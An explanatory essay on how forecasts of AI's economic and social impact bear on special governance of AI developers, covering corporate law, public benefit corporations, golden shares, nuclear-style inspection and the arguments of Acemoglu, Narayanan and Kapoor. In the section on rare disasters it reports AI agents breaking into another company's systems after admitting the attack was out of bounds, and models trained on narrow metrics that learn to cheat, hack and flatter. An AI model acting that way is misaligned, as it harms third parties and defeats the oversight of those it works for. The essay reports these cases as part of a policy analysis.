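# How forecasts of AI's societal impact bear on the case for special governance of AI developers

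## How companies are normally governed, and what special governance would add

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In most respects they resemble other companies: managers run them, directors supervise the managers, investors have a claim on the profits, and the companies are subject to public law. Some researchers, officials and AI executives doubt that this is enough for a technology that might transform the economy or endanger large numbers of people. They propose special governance, meaning rules on the leadership, ownership or oversight of AI developers that go beyond those for an ordinary large company. Other people expect AI to matter about as much as earlier business software did, and see no reason to single out the firms that make it. People therefore disagree about governance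 partly because they disagree about forecasts, but their arguments are hard to follow without knowing what the ordinary rules already do.

### Who controls an ordinary company

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and take on debt in its own name. People who invest in it receive shares, each of which normally carries a vote and a right to part of any profit. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), the main international standard, gives shareholders the right to elect and remove board members and to approve a few fundamental changes, such as a sale of the company. Shareholders leave strategy and operations to the board and its management team, because a large and varied group cannot run a business by voting on each decision. The board appoints the managers and replaces them when necessary.

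Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose statutes set out who controls a company. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win. The board directs the company's business under the Code's *Directors and Officers*, which also lets the holders of a majority of shares remove any director, with or without cause. The board hires and fires the chief executive, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Shareholders who want to remove the chief executive must therefore persuade the directors or replace them.

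Founders and investors can change nearly all of these defaults in the company's charter. A charter may give some shares more votes than others. It may stagger the directors' terms, in which case shareholders can normally remove a director only for cause. It may also let one class of shares elect its own directors, which is how Anthropic lets a trust with no stake in its profits choose board members. In young companies, a few funds usually have control. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms buy preferred shares, take board seats and together often hold a majority of the votes, which gives them influence over budgets, senior appointments and any sale. "Shareholder control" can therefore mean control by millions of pension savers, a few investment firms or one founder.

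Directors and senior managers have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, usually the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing and breaking the law for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain. The duty of care requires them to make informed decisions. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Courts generally find a breach of the duty of care only when directors were grossly negligent, and even then the company's charter can excuse them from paying damages, which it cannot do for disloyalty. In practice, fiduciary duty guards against directors enriching themselves much better than it guards against honest misjudgments of risk.

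Directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh the interests of employees, customers or neighbours only so far as doing so also serves the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's memorandum *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) conclude in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that when an AI company's safety and profit conflict, the legal norm favours profit. They add that the business judgment rule still gives safety-minded managers considerable discretion, because courts seldom ask whether a cautious decision was the most profitable one. A chief executive who delays a product to test it further is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over the delay, and is more likely to lose the confidence of the board or of the investors who elect it.

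### Limits from outside the company

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the company leaves it out of its calculations. Much of the public law that applies to every company exists to deal with externalities or the abuse of market power.

Liability is the oldest of these limits. People injured by a company can sue it for damages, but they usually have to prove that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the injury. The threat of damages gives the company a reason to take care, at least for harms it could afford to pay for. Competition law forbids companies to fix prices or abuse a dominant position, and lets authorities block mergers. It may also keep rivals from agreeing to slow AI development. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to publish audited accounts and disclose the risks that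 matter to investors. These disclosures cover dangers to third parties mainly when they could lower the share price, and private companies have to disclose far less.

Sector regulators license or inspect particular activities, such as selling medicines, flying aircraft or taking deposits. They already cover many uses of AI, because a bank that uses a model to decide on loans has to obey lending law whoever built the model. But their authority is generally over how a model is used, and the company that trains a general-purpose model may be separated by several contracts from the hospital or bank that uses it.

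Whether these limits are enough depends on the harm. McDonnell and Rozenshtein arrange harms by scale. The smallest affect individuals, as when an AI system gives someone bad health advice or defames them, and courts have long experience with such injuries. Mid-sized harms, such as propaganda, surveillance and job losses, are spread over many people, and no single victim has much of a case. The largest come from weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that themselves act against humanity. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also count large benefits that the developer does not capture, such as faster innovation across the economy, so an externality is not by itself an argument for restraint. They doubt that conventional regulation can cope with the worst cases, because regulators know less than the firms, research can move abroad, and governments may want the technology for their own armed forces.

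### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The form is meant to change what directors aim at without changing who elects them. Delaware introduced it in 2013, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or soon plan to. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the form, each with further governance arrangements of its own.

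The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* allows only shareholders to enforce the duty to balance. To sue, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion of stock before a stock market listing and $2 million after it. Directors owe no duty to the public or to the people the company affects. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report. Since 2020, shareholders have no longer needed a supermajority to convert the company back into a conventional one.

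The first court decision on what directors of public benefit corporations owe their shareholders, *Drakes Landing*, came from the Delaware Court of Chancery on 29 July 2026. It concerned MPower, a lender to international students that ran short of cash and accepted a rescue from two of its existing creditors. The terms let the creditors convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the previous funding round, which raised their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that this rule cannot apply to directors who are required by statute to balance three interests (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit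 Corporations*).

The judge dismissed the case under a safe harbour in the statute. It protects any balancing decision that is informed and free of conflicts, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The plaintiffs had complained only that the directors didn't search hard enough for a better price. Cooley notes that, to succeed, they would also have had to allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit and the other people affected.

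The ruling lets directors put a mission ahead of the price but does little to make them do so, because the same safe harbour protects a board that properly considers the mission and then puts the price first. Two years earlier, McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly argued that statements of purpose, duties and disclosure will do little to restrain a company that treats the public interest as a pretext. They considered the power to choose the directors far more important than the charter's wording.

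### Leadership, ownership and oversight

Proposals for AI developers go further than the public benefit corporation by changing at least one of three things: who may lead the company, who owns it, and who monitors it and can intervene. Other industries already have working examples of each.

British banking offers an example of special governance over who leads a company. Since 2016, financial firms have needed a regulator's approval before appointing anyone to a senior management post. Firms still choose the candidates, but the regulator can reject anyone it doesn't consider fit and proper for the job. Parliament set up the regime after the financial crisis of 2008, when confidence in supervision was low. The government now considers parts of it mere paperwork, and HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announces plans to reduce the number of posts that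 need advance approval and to let firms notify the regulator of some appointments instead. Delay seems to be a minor problem, since the FCA (2026), one of the two regulators involved, decided 94.7% of recent applications within two months.

Owning shares ordinarily brings both income and control, but a government can take one without the other. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025, the US government took a "golden share", a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. Without the president's consent, the company cannot move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shut factories or transfer production or jobs abroad, as Fortune (2025) reported. The share pays no dividend and the government cannot sell it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). It does carry a board seat, which Trump (2025) filled with a Commerce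 Department lawyer in a letter to the company. A public fund that held non-voting shares in an AI developer would instead have a claim on income but no control. A government's veto can also be tied to one person. Spotlight PA (2025) found that U.S. Steel's charter requires the written consent of Donald J. Trump by name while he is president, and that of the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

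Nuclear power is an example of close oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since 1978, with at least two at each plant. They walk through the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from staff, and the NRC can take enforcement action. To keep inspectors independent, the NRC moves them after at most seven years and discourages them from socialising with plant employees. Some proposals for AI adapt this idea by placing an outside safety assessor, called an embedded evaluator, inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Nuclear oversight has also become lighter. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, changes adopted in March 2026, together with others made or proposed since 2025, cut baseline inspection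 hours by 38% while keeping two inspectors at every plant. The commission based the changes it adopted in March on 25 years of plant performance data, and nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI.

A company can have one of the three without the others. A bank with vetted executives may be owned by private investors, and a state-owned company may have no outside inspector. An argument for one therefore doesn't by itself justify the others, though people who favour "public control of AI" sometimes argue as if it did.

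### Three expectations about AI

Forecasts of AI's effects vary along a continuum, but most of the argument about governance turns on three of them.

The first forecast is that AI's effects will be modest. AI would raise productivity somewhat, change many jobs and abolish some, much as earlier office and factory technology did. The second is that AI will transform society over decades. People who hold this view expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, but they expect it to arrive at the pace of diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, professions and governments. They expect bottlenecks, such as clinical trials or slow organisational change, to limit what better AI can achieve along the way. The third is that AI will transform society within years. The usual reason for expecting this is recursive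 self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress accelerates. Many who expect this also expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

The size of AI's effect and the speed at which it arrives are separate questions. If every office worker adopted an AI assistant within two years and it saved each of them one hour in a forty-hour week, AI would have spread very fast but would save only about 2.5% of their working time. If AI eventually doubled what an economy would otherwise have produced, the doubling would take about 70 years at an extra 1% of growth a year and five years at an extra 15%. Society would have three generations to adjust at the slower rate and a single parliamentary term at the faster one.

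The size of AI's impact mainly affects how much is at stake, and so how much expense and inconvenience a rule could justify. Its speed affects whether anyone has time to notice and correct a mistake. Britain's regime for bank executives came into force eight years after the crisis that prompted it. The first ruling on directors' duties in a public benefit corporation came about eighteen months after the cash shortage that set off the case. Delays like these are tolerable when a change takes forty years, but a change that takes five could be over before they end.

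Even a firm forecast is not enough to justify special governance. A large change in the economy might call for new taxes, better schools or stronger hospitals without any change to company boards. Justifying rules about who runs an AI developer also requires believing that decisions inside a few companies will do much to determine how things turn out, and that the proposed rule would improve those decisions. People who share a forecast often disagree on both points. One then has to work out what each of the three expectations implies for who should lead, own and be able to overrule AI companies, and which rules make sense while nobody knows which expectation is right.

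## The view that AI's effects will be modest

The best-known case for expecting modest effects comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who won the Nobel prize in 2024. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, released that year, estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years.

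### How Acemoglu reaches his estimate

Acemoglu treats the economy as a list of tasks, such as drafting a contract or welding a joint, and assumes that AI raises productivity by making some of them cheaper. Under Hulten's theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, productivity across the whole economy rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP. For example, if a task that makes up 2% of GDP becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%. Acemoglu therefore needs to know only how much of the economy AI will affect and how much it will save there, and he takes both estimates from existing studies.

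His inputs appear side by side with those of other economists in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of GDP. Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. On these tasks AI would cut labour costs by 27%. Labour accounts for only 53.5% of what the tasks cost, so the saving on the total cost is about 14.4%. The gain in productivity is 14.4% of 4.6%:

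0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

This gain would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the United States economy. Annual growth would be about 0.07 percentage points higher, which few people would notice. Acemoglu suspected that even this estimate was too high, because most experiments with AI use easy, well-defined tasks, and much real work is harder and less well defined.

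Because the formula multiplies its inputs, small disagreements about them compound. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and estimated a gain ten times as large.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
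| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

The formula also limits how large the answer can be. Even if AI took over every task in the economy, a 27% saving on labour costs would raise productivity by only about 14%, as a one-time gain. Anything larger would have to come from much deeper savings, new products or faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises him for dismissing faster research in a sentence, although a modest shift towards computer-driven research could double the rate of productivity growth. Acemoglu accepts that much larger gains are conceivable. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that they would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that he doubts it is near. His low figure therefore depends largely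 on a judgement that the formula can't test, about how soon AI will be able to do difficult work reliably.

### Whether the estimate has changed

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. The version published in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025 kept the figure of 0.66%, and in June 2026 Lichtenberg still reported an estimate of about 0.55%, with roughly 5% of tasks profitably automated. A month later, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he wanted to revise the number. Acemoglu said he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically". He said the models had improved faster than he expected, but the applications that would let ordinary firms use them had developed more slowly. He acknowledged that AI agents might change this within two or three years by producing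 software that small businesses could buy off the shelf.

Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as information technology did in the late 1990s. That is more than seven times Acemoglu's rate. Acemoglu replied that the 1990s boom followed about twenty years of investment, and that growth over the whole period was unremarkable. He expects the decade to 2034 to look similar, with one or two very good years.

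Measured gains don't yet contradict this view. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios, including a similar one. In that "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment.

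Not all economists who reject the most dramatic forecasts expect AI's effects to be modest. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, but they consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline. Growth at that rate would double an economy in 14 to 18 years. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and doubt only that it will show up quickly in GDP.

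### The case for relying on general law

If AI will matter about as much as earlier software did, the law that governs other software should be enough. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, takes a position of this kind. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". On this view, the danger is that people who expect superintelligence will demand sweeping controls to stop it, and that governments will impose those controls on ordinary computing.

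The fear of superintelligence assumes that a system would be capable across nearly all intellectual work, pursue aims that nobody gave it, and be able to turn its intelligence into power over the physical world. Any one of these assumptions could be false. Gans and Acemoglu, economists who disagree about regulation, both question the second assumption in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). Gans points out that a person always chooses the objective that a machine-learning system is trained to pursue. Acemoglu adds that plants and insects pursue goals without being intelligent in the usual sense, so goal-driven behaviour is poor evidence of a superior mind. Neither point shows that such behaviour is safe, and Gans notes that AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about systems that pursue badly specified objectives.

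Mueller's more practical argument, in *It's Just Distributed Computing*, is that "artificial intelligence" is a label for many different machine-learning applications that run on a worldwide system of networked computers. He uses three case studies to show that large-scale applications like these have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same policy concerns as AI does now. If he is right, existing law on matters such as lending and defamation is enough, and it has the advantage of tailoring rules to particular uses. A special regime for the companies that train models would apply to harmless and harmful uses alike, and it would be hard to confine to AI because the same chips and data centres also run other kinds of computing.

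Gans makes a related case for correcting mistakes after they happen. He argues that if governments had restricted AI to approved settings from the start, most people would not be using it, start-ups could not have built on it, and only a few organisations could have experimented with it. Society manages people's flaws mostly by dealing with the harm they cause, and he is optimistic that it can manage AI in the same way.

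This argument is strongest for harms that are limited, visible and easy to trace to a particular use. It doesn't depend on the claim that AGI is an illusion, which has become harder to defend as general-purpose models have improved. Someone could expect AGI within ten years and still think lending law is the right way to address biased lending. The argument is weaker where the harm comes from the developer itself or is too large to compensate for afterwards.

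### The case for regulating AI companies now

Acemoglu draws nearly the opposite conclusion from his own forecast. In Toronto in April 2026, he said that widespread automation would take longer than AI executives predict, and called this "good news if you want to actually do regulation". *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Acemoglu wants a democratic framework for controlling very powerful companies and individuals, and slower automation would leave time to build one.

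Small productivity gains are compatible with large shifts in income and power. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with an AI service that costs $45,000. If the service costs that much to run and the clerk finds equally productive work elsewhere, the economy gains $5,000 a year. But $45,000 a year that used to go to a worker now goes to an AI company and its suppliers, and the clerk may have to accept lower pay. Many such replacements could make the seller of the service rich and influential while barely changing average productivity.

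Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, blamed the industry's aims for this pattern. The leading laboratories were trying to build autonomous systems that outperform people, when they could have built tools that help people do more. They argued that this was wasteful and dangerous because it slowed productivity growth and concentrated decisions in a small engineering elite. They cited research on the US economy from 1947 to 1987, when technologies that displaced workers and technologies that created new work for them were largely in balance. After that, displacement outpaced the creation of new work, labour's share of income fell and productivity growth slowed. Their example of concentration was OpenAI, where a staff of about 150 directed Microsoft's $1 billion investment in the language model GPT-3. They estimated that this was about as much capital per employee as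 the Soviet Union's central planning agency controlled in 1975.

The historical evidence supports a worry about automation better than one about AI developers in particular. The slowdown began in the 1970s, decades before today's models, and Siddarth and colleagues list several other causes, including industrial concentration and weaker regulation. AI developers also may not keep their market power. Cowen pressed Acemoglu on this, pointing out that many large American companies already use cheap open models, often Chinese ones, which anyone can download and run. Acemoglu put the chance that competition will move profits from model makers to chip makers or application companies at about 30%, a number he admitted making up. But he took the sums going into a few developers as a sign that investors expected a winner-take-all market.

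Competition law already covers monopolies, so supporters of further regulation have to explain why it isn't enough. Acemoglu argues in *Harms of AI* that the damage comes from how companies and governments develop and use the technology, and that more competition may not change this. Five rival companies selling software to replace clerks would displace as many clerks as one monopoly, and perhaps more, because they would charge less. He wants policy to steer research towards "pro-worker AI", which would let nurses or electricians do things they couldn't do before. But he told Cowen that he has never wanted a regulator to decide which AI counts as pro-worker and forbid the rest.

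Other advocates argue from rights rather than productivity. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, does not forecast modest growth, but its case for regulation would hold even if growth were modest. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), cites harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by algorithms and poor conditions for the workers who train AI. In research on elections in Germany and Switzerland, the organisation found that chatbot safeguards against misinformation did not effectively protect regional candidates. It wants companies to assess their systems' effects on fundamental rights and to involve the people affected in the assessments.

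Loi and colleagues also think talk of superintelligence suits the industry, because a company that funds research on human extinction looks responsible without risking its current revenue, whereas a rule against discriminatory products would cost it money now. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise of AGI makes the companies' present course appear inevitable. Mueller and these critics agree that the idea of AGI distorts policy but disagree about whom the distortion helps. He expects it to lead to excessive control of computing, while they expect it to let companies escape responsibility for what they already do.

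### Small average gains and rare disasters

A forecast of AI's average benefits does not predict its worst outcomes, so people cannot infer from small gains that AI needs no special rules. A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens, for example, adds almost nothing to GDP, but it still needs containment because a virus that escaped from it could kill millions of people.

The same holds for AI if it carries a comparable risk. Acemoglu's estimate implies a benefit of roughly $200 billion a year to an economy the size of the United States'. A 1% chance each year of a disaster that cost $20 trillion would cancel that benefit. Loi and colleagues distrust such calculations because the probabilities are personal guesses and because some advocates multiply them by the value of countless future generations, which then outweighs every other consideration. This calculation leaves out future generations,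 but the 1% is invented. Anyone who wants strict rules should offer some evidence that the risk is real, though a low growth forecast is not evidence against it.

Acemoglu himself thinks current models are hazardous. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while pursuing goals they had been given. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu attributes such behavior to "distorted intelligence", which he suspects arises when developers train models to score well on narrow measures such as user approval or completed tasks. He compares the models to cars with impressive engines and faulty steering and brakes. He sees no compelling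 evidence that models would escape human control if they were better trained and monitored.

On this account, a model's unreliability can explain both a low growth forecast and a serious hazard. A careful firm will give an unreliable model few tasks, which keeps the productivity gain small, but the model does damage when a careless firm gives it too many. Misuse can also do serious harm without an economic boom. Krugman (2026), in *Hack Apocalypse Now*, warned that AI-assisted hacking might make the internet unusable within months. His timetable is speculative, but AI had already found serious flaws in the programming language PHP, and their discovery led governments to take websites offline.

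A natural reply is that these dangers call for rules on the hazard, not a change in who owns the company. A virus is equally dangerous in a university, a private firm or an army laboratory, so containment rules should apply to whoever handles it. Acemoglu likewise proposes confining models to clearly defined domains, such as legal work, and having developers train them on simpler measures that are harder to game. Such rules would also cover new companies that nobody had thought to nationalise or put under a special board, and they would avoid making the state both owner and regulator.

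Gans objects that treating AI like a man-made pathogen stops the experimentation through which people discover what it is good for. The comparison is imperfect, since most of AI's value depends on wide use, while a virus is useful only in the laboratory. But the objection is weaker if the modest forecast is correct. If AI will add only 0.66% to productivity in ten years, rules that prevented half of that gain would cost the economy about a third of one per cent. People who expect little from AI therefore have less reason than others to fear that caution will be costly, unless they think the rules would block discoveries that the forecast leaves out.

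Rules on the hazard may still have to cover what developers do internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so a law that covered only customers' use of a model would not have applied to them. Inspectors would need access to the company's own tests and internal use of its models, which is already a form of special oversight, though it requires no change of ownership. US nuclear plants similarly have resident government inspectors, and many are privately owned.

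A company's ownership and leadership are harder to ignore if it can weaken the rules that govern it. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that the largest AI companies combine concentrated ownership with regulatory capture, meaning influence over the officials who are supposed to supervise them. A government that expects slow change can expect to have years to notice capture and respond with stricter lobbying rules, antitrust cases or better-funded inspectors before it considers taking shares or choosing executives. The case for waiting depends on that forecast. In the same Toronto speech in which he welcomed the time available for regulation, Acemoglu said what would follow if developers did achieve AGI: "Goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs."

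## The view that AI will transform society, but slowly

Acemoglu's low forecast rests on doubts about AI's abilities, but Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change even if AI keeps improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to put a new technology to use.

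### From a new model to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Then people adopt the product, and eventually organisations and laws adapt to it.

Each stage has its own obstacles, and Narayanan lists the main ones in his World Bank conference slides, which are also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others. A model may be right often enough to impress people but not often enough for a business to depend on it. Users have to learn what the product is good for, and firms may have to reorganise before it saves them much. Electricity, for example, did little for factories' productivity until they changed how they worked, which took decades.

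The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from use. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, needed only hours of practice. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but over more than two decades. Each round required driving on real roads, and developers couldn't put many cars on them until the cars were fairly safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever mistakes can do serious harm and nobody can simulate the task well.

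One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies hospital software, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It had seemed accurate in internal tests, but outside researchers found that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who didn't, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the tool for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. Narayanan and Kapoor take the episode as evidence that developers can't foresee every situation in which a complex model will be used. They think this is a major reason hospitals, courts and insurers still make most predictions about individuals with decades-old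 statistical methods.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It outperformed the first version at all four. But when it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have faced roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one. The risk score that should trigger an alarm also varied, from 14 out of 100 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital couldn't safely copy the threshold used elsewhere.

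The example supports the claim that better technology spreads slowly. In August 2025, three years after the improved version came out, 95 health care organisations used it and more than 100 still used the old one. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because hundreds of hospitals had installed the first version despite its faults. Slow adoption gives people time to check a product, but they don't always use that time. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

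### What "normal" means

By calling AI a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mean that it is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply a small effect on society. They compare the coming change in work to the industrial revolution, and expect people to spend more and more of their working time specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They offer this outlook as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

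On this view, AI's effects on society can be hard to predict even if AI is a "normal" technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, points out that companion chatbots and their effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers. It also cites a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Kokotajlo's predictions about the technology were strikingly accurate, but his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded. If even good forecasters of technology can't foresee its social effects, governments need to be able to respond to surprises.

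The guide also warns readers against treating each new model as evidence for or against the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a disappointing release or a breakthrough is only weak evidence either way. Rapid change in how firms, hospitals and governments work would be much better evidence against the thesis.

The essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified systems and needs separate analysis. Shin (2025), who summarised a discussion of the essay among machine-learning practitioners, reports that the omission troubled the group. Armies face much weaker checks on adopting AI than hospitals do. They work in secret with little outside oversight, and competition may push them to deploy weapons before making them safe.

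### Rules on uses, and resilience

If benefits and harms arise mainly when people use AI, many people besides the developer can influence them. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool before buying it, a regulator can refuse to approve it, and a court can hold a careless doctor liable. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most rules to apply to particular uses of AI.

They illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A request for a polite message about an overdue invoice could come from an accountant or a thief, and the model has no way to distinguish them, so its developer can't block the thief without also denying the accountant a useful service. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better because they operate where the attack happens, and they also stop phishing emails written without AI.

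This reasoning weakens the case for special rules about who leads or owns an AI developer. The chief executive of a developer controls the model and some of the products, but has little say over how hospitals reorganise or what legislatures permit. Replacing that person with someone wiser would change only the first steps of a long process. The argument is weaker for a company that dominates several steps at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about concentrated power, which they treat as a familiar danger of capitalism that AI could make worse.

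Their answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whoever caused it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to prepare for powerful AI as well as try to modify what it can do. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain what resilience would involve. Governments could counter hacking by helping schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to search their own systems for flaws, and by paying outside experts who report flaws. They could counter biological attacks by tightening the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. An attacker with AI-generated instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives defenders several chances to intervene.

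The history of computer security makes Kapoor and Narayanan fairly optimistic. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. These programs helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. But for a period in the early internet, teenagers could take down major shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect the transition to AI to be rough for organisations with weak defences.

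### Why they oppose restricting AI to a few developers

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that try to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, for example by licensing only a few trusted developers. Their most practical objection is that it wouldn't last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known. In an earlier post on their site, then called AI Snake Oil, they argued that licensing would delay the spread of powerful AI by a few years at most, because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. By 2026 they thought the delay might be only a few months, since models that anyone could download were only that far behind the best.

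They also expect restrictions to escalate. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to control downloadable models, then paid access to the developers' own models, and perhaps eventually what researchers publish. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

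Finally, they argue that restricting access to AI models makes society more fragile. If a handful of companies hold the most powerful models, those companies gain economic and political power, and everyone depends on their security. If access then widens suddenly, because of a theft or a cheaper training method, defenders will have had little practice. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly criticises limits on access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, arguing that the company and the federal government concentrated control in a few firms while underfunding long-term defences against hacking.

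Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that restrictions can't last but thinks many of their opponents end the argument too soon. She writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that people still need a solution if AI will eventually enable catastrophic misuse. She argues that delay is worthwhile if people use it to build defences, and proposes doing so during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in an expensive model and its arrival on ordinary computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a limited version of this. They say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention.

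They require stronger justification for what they call extraordinary measures. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, if it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers. A licence that a minister could refuse because a model might help criminals would meet the first two criteria, and the third if the minister had created the scheme by decree. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that safety doesn't require "extraordinary steps like pausing AI or banning open source AI".

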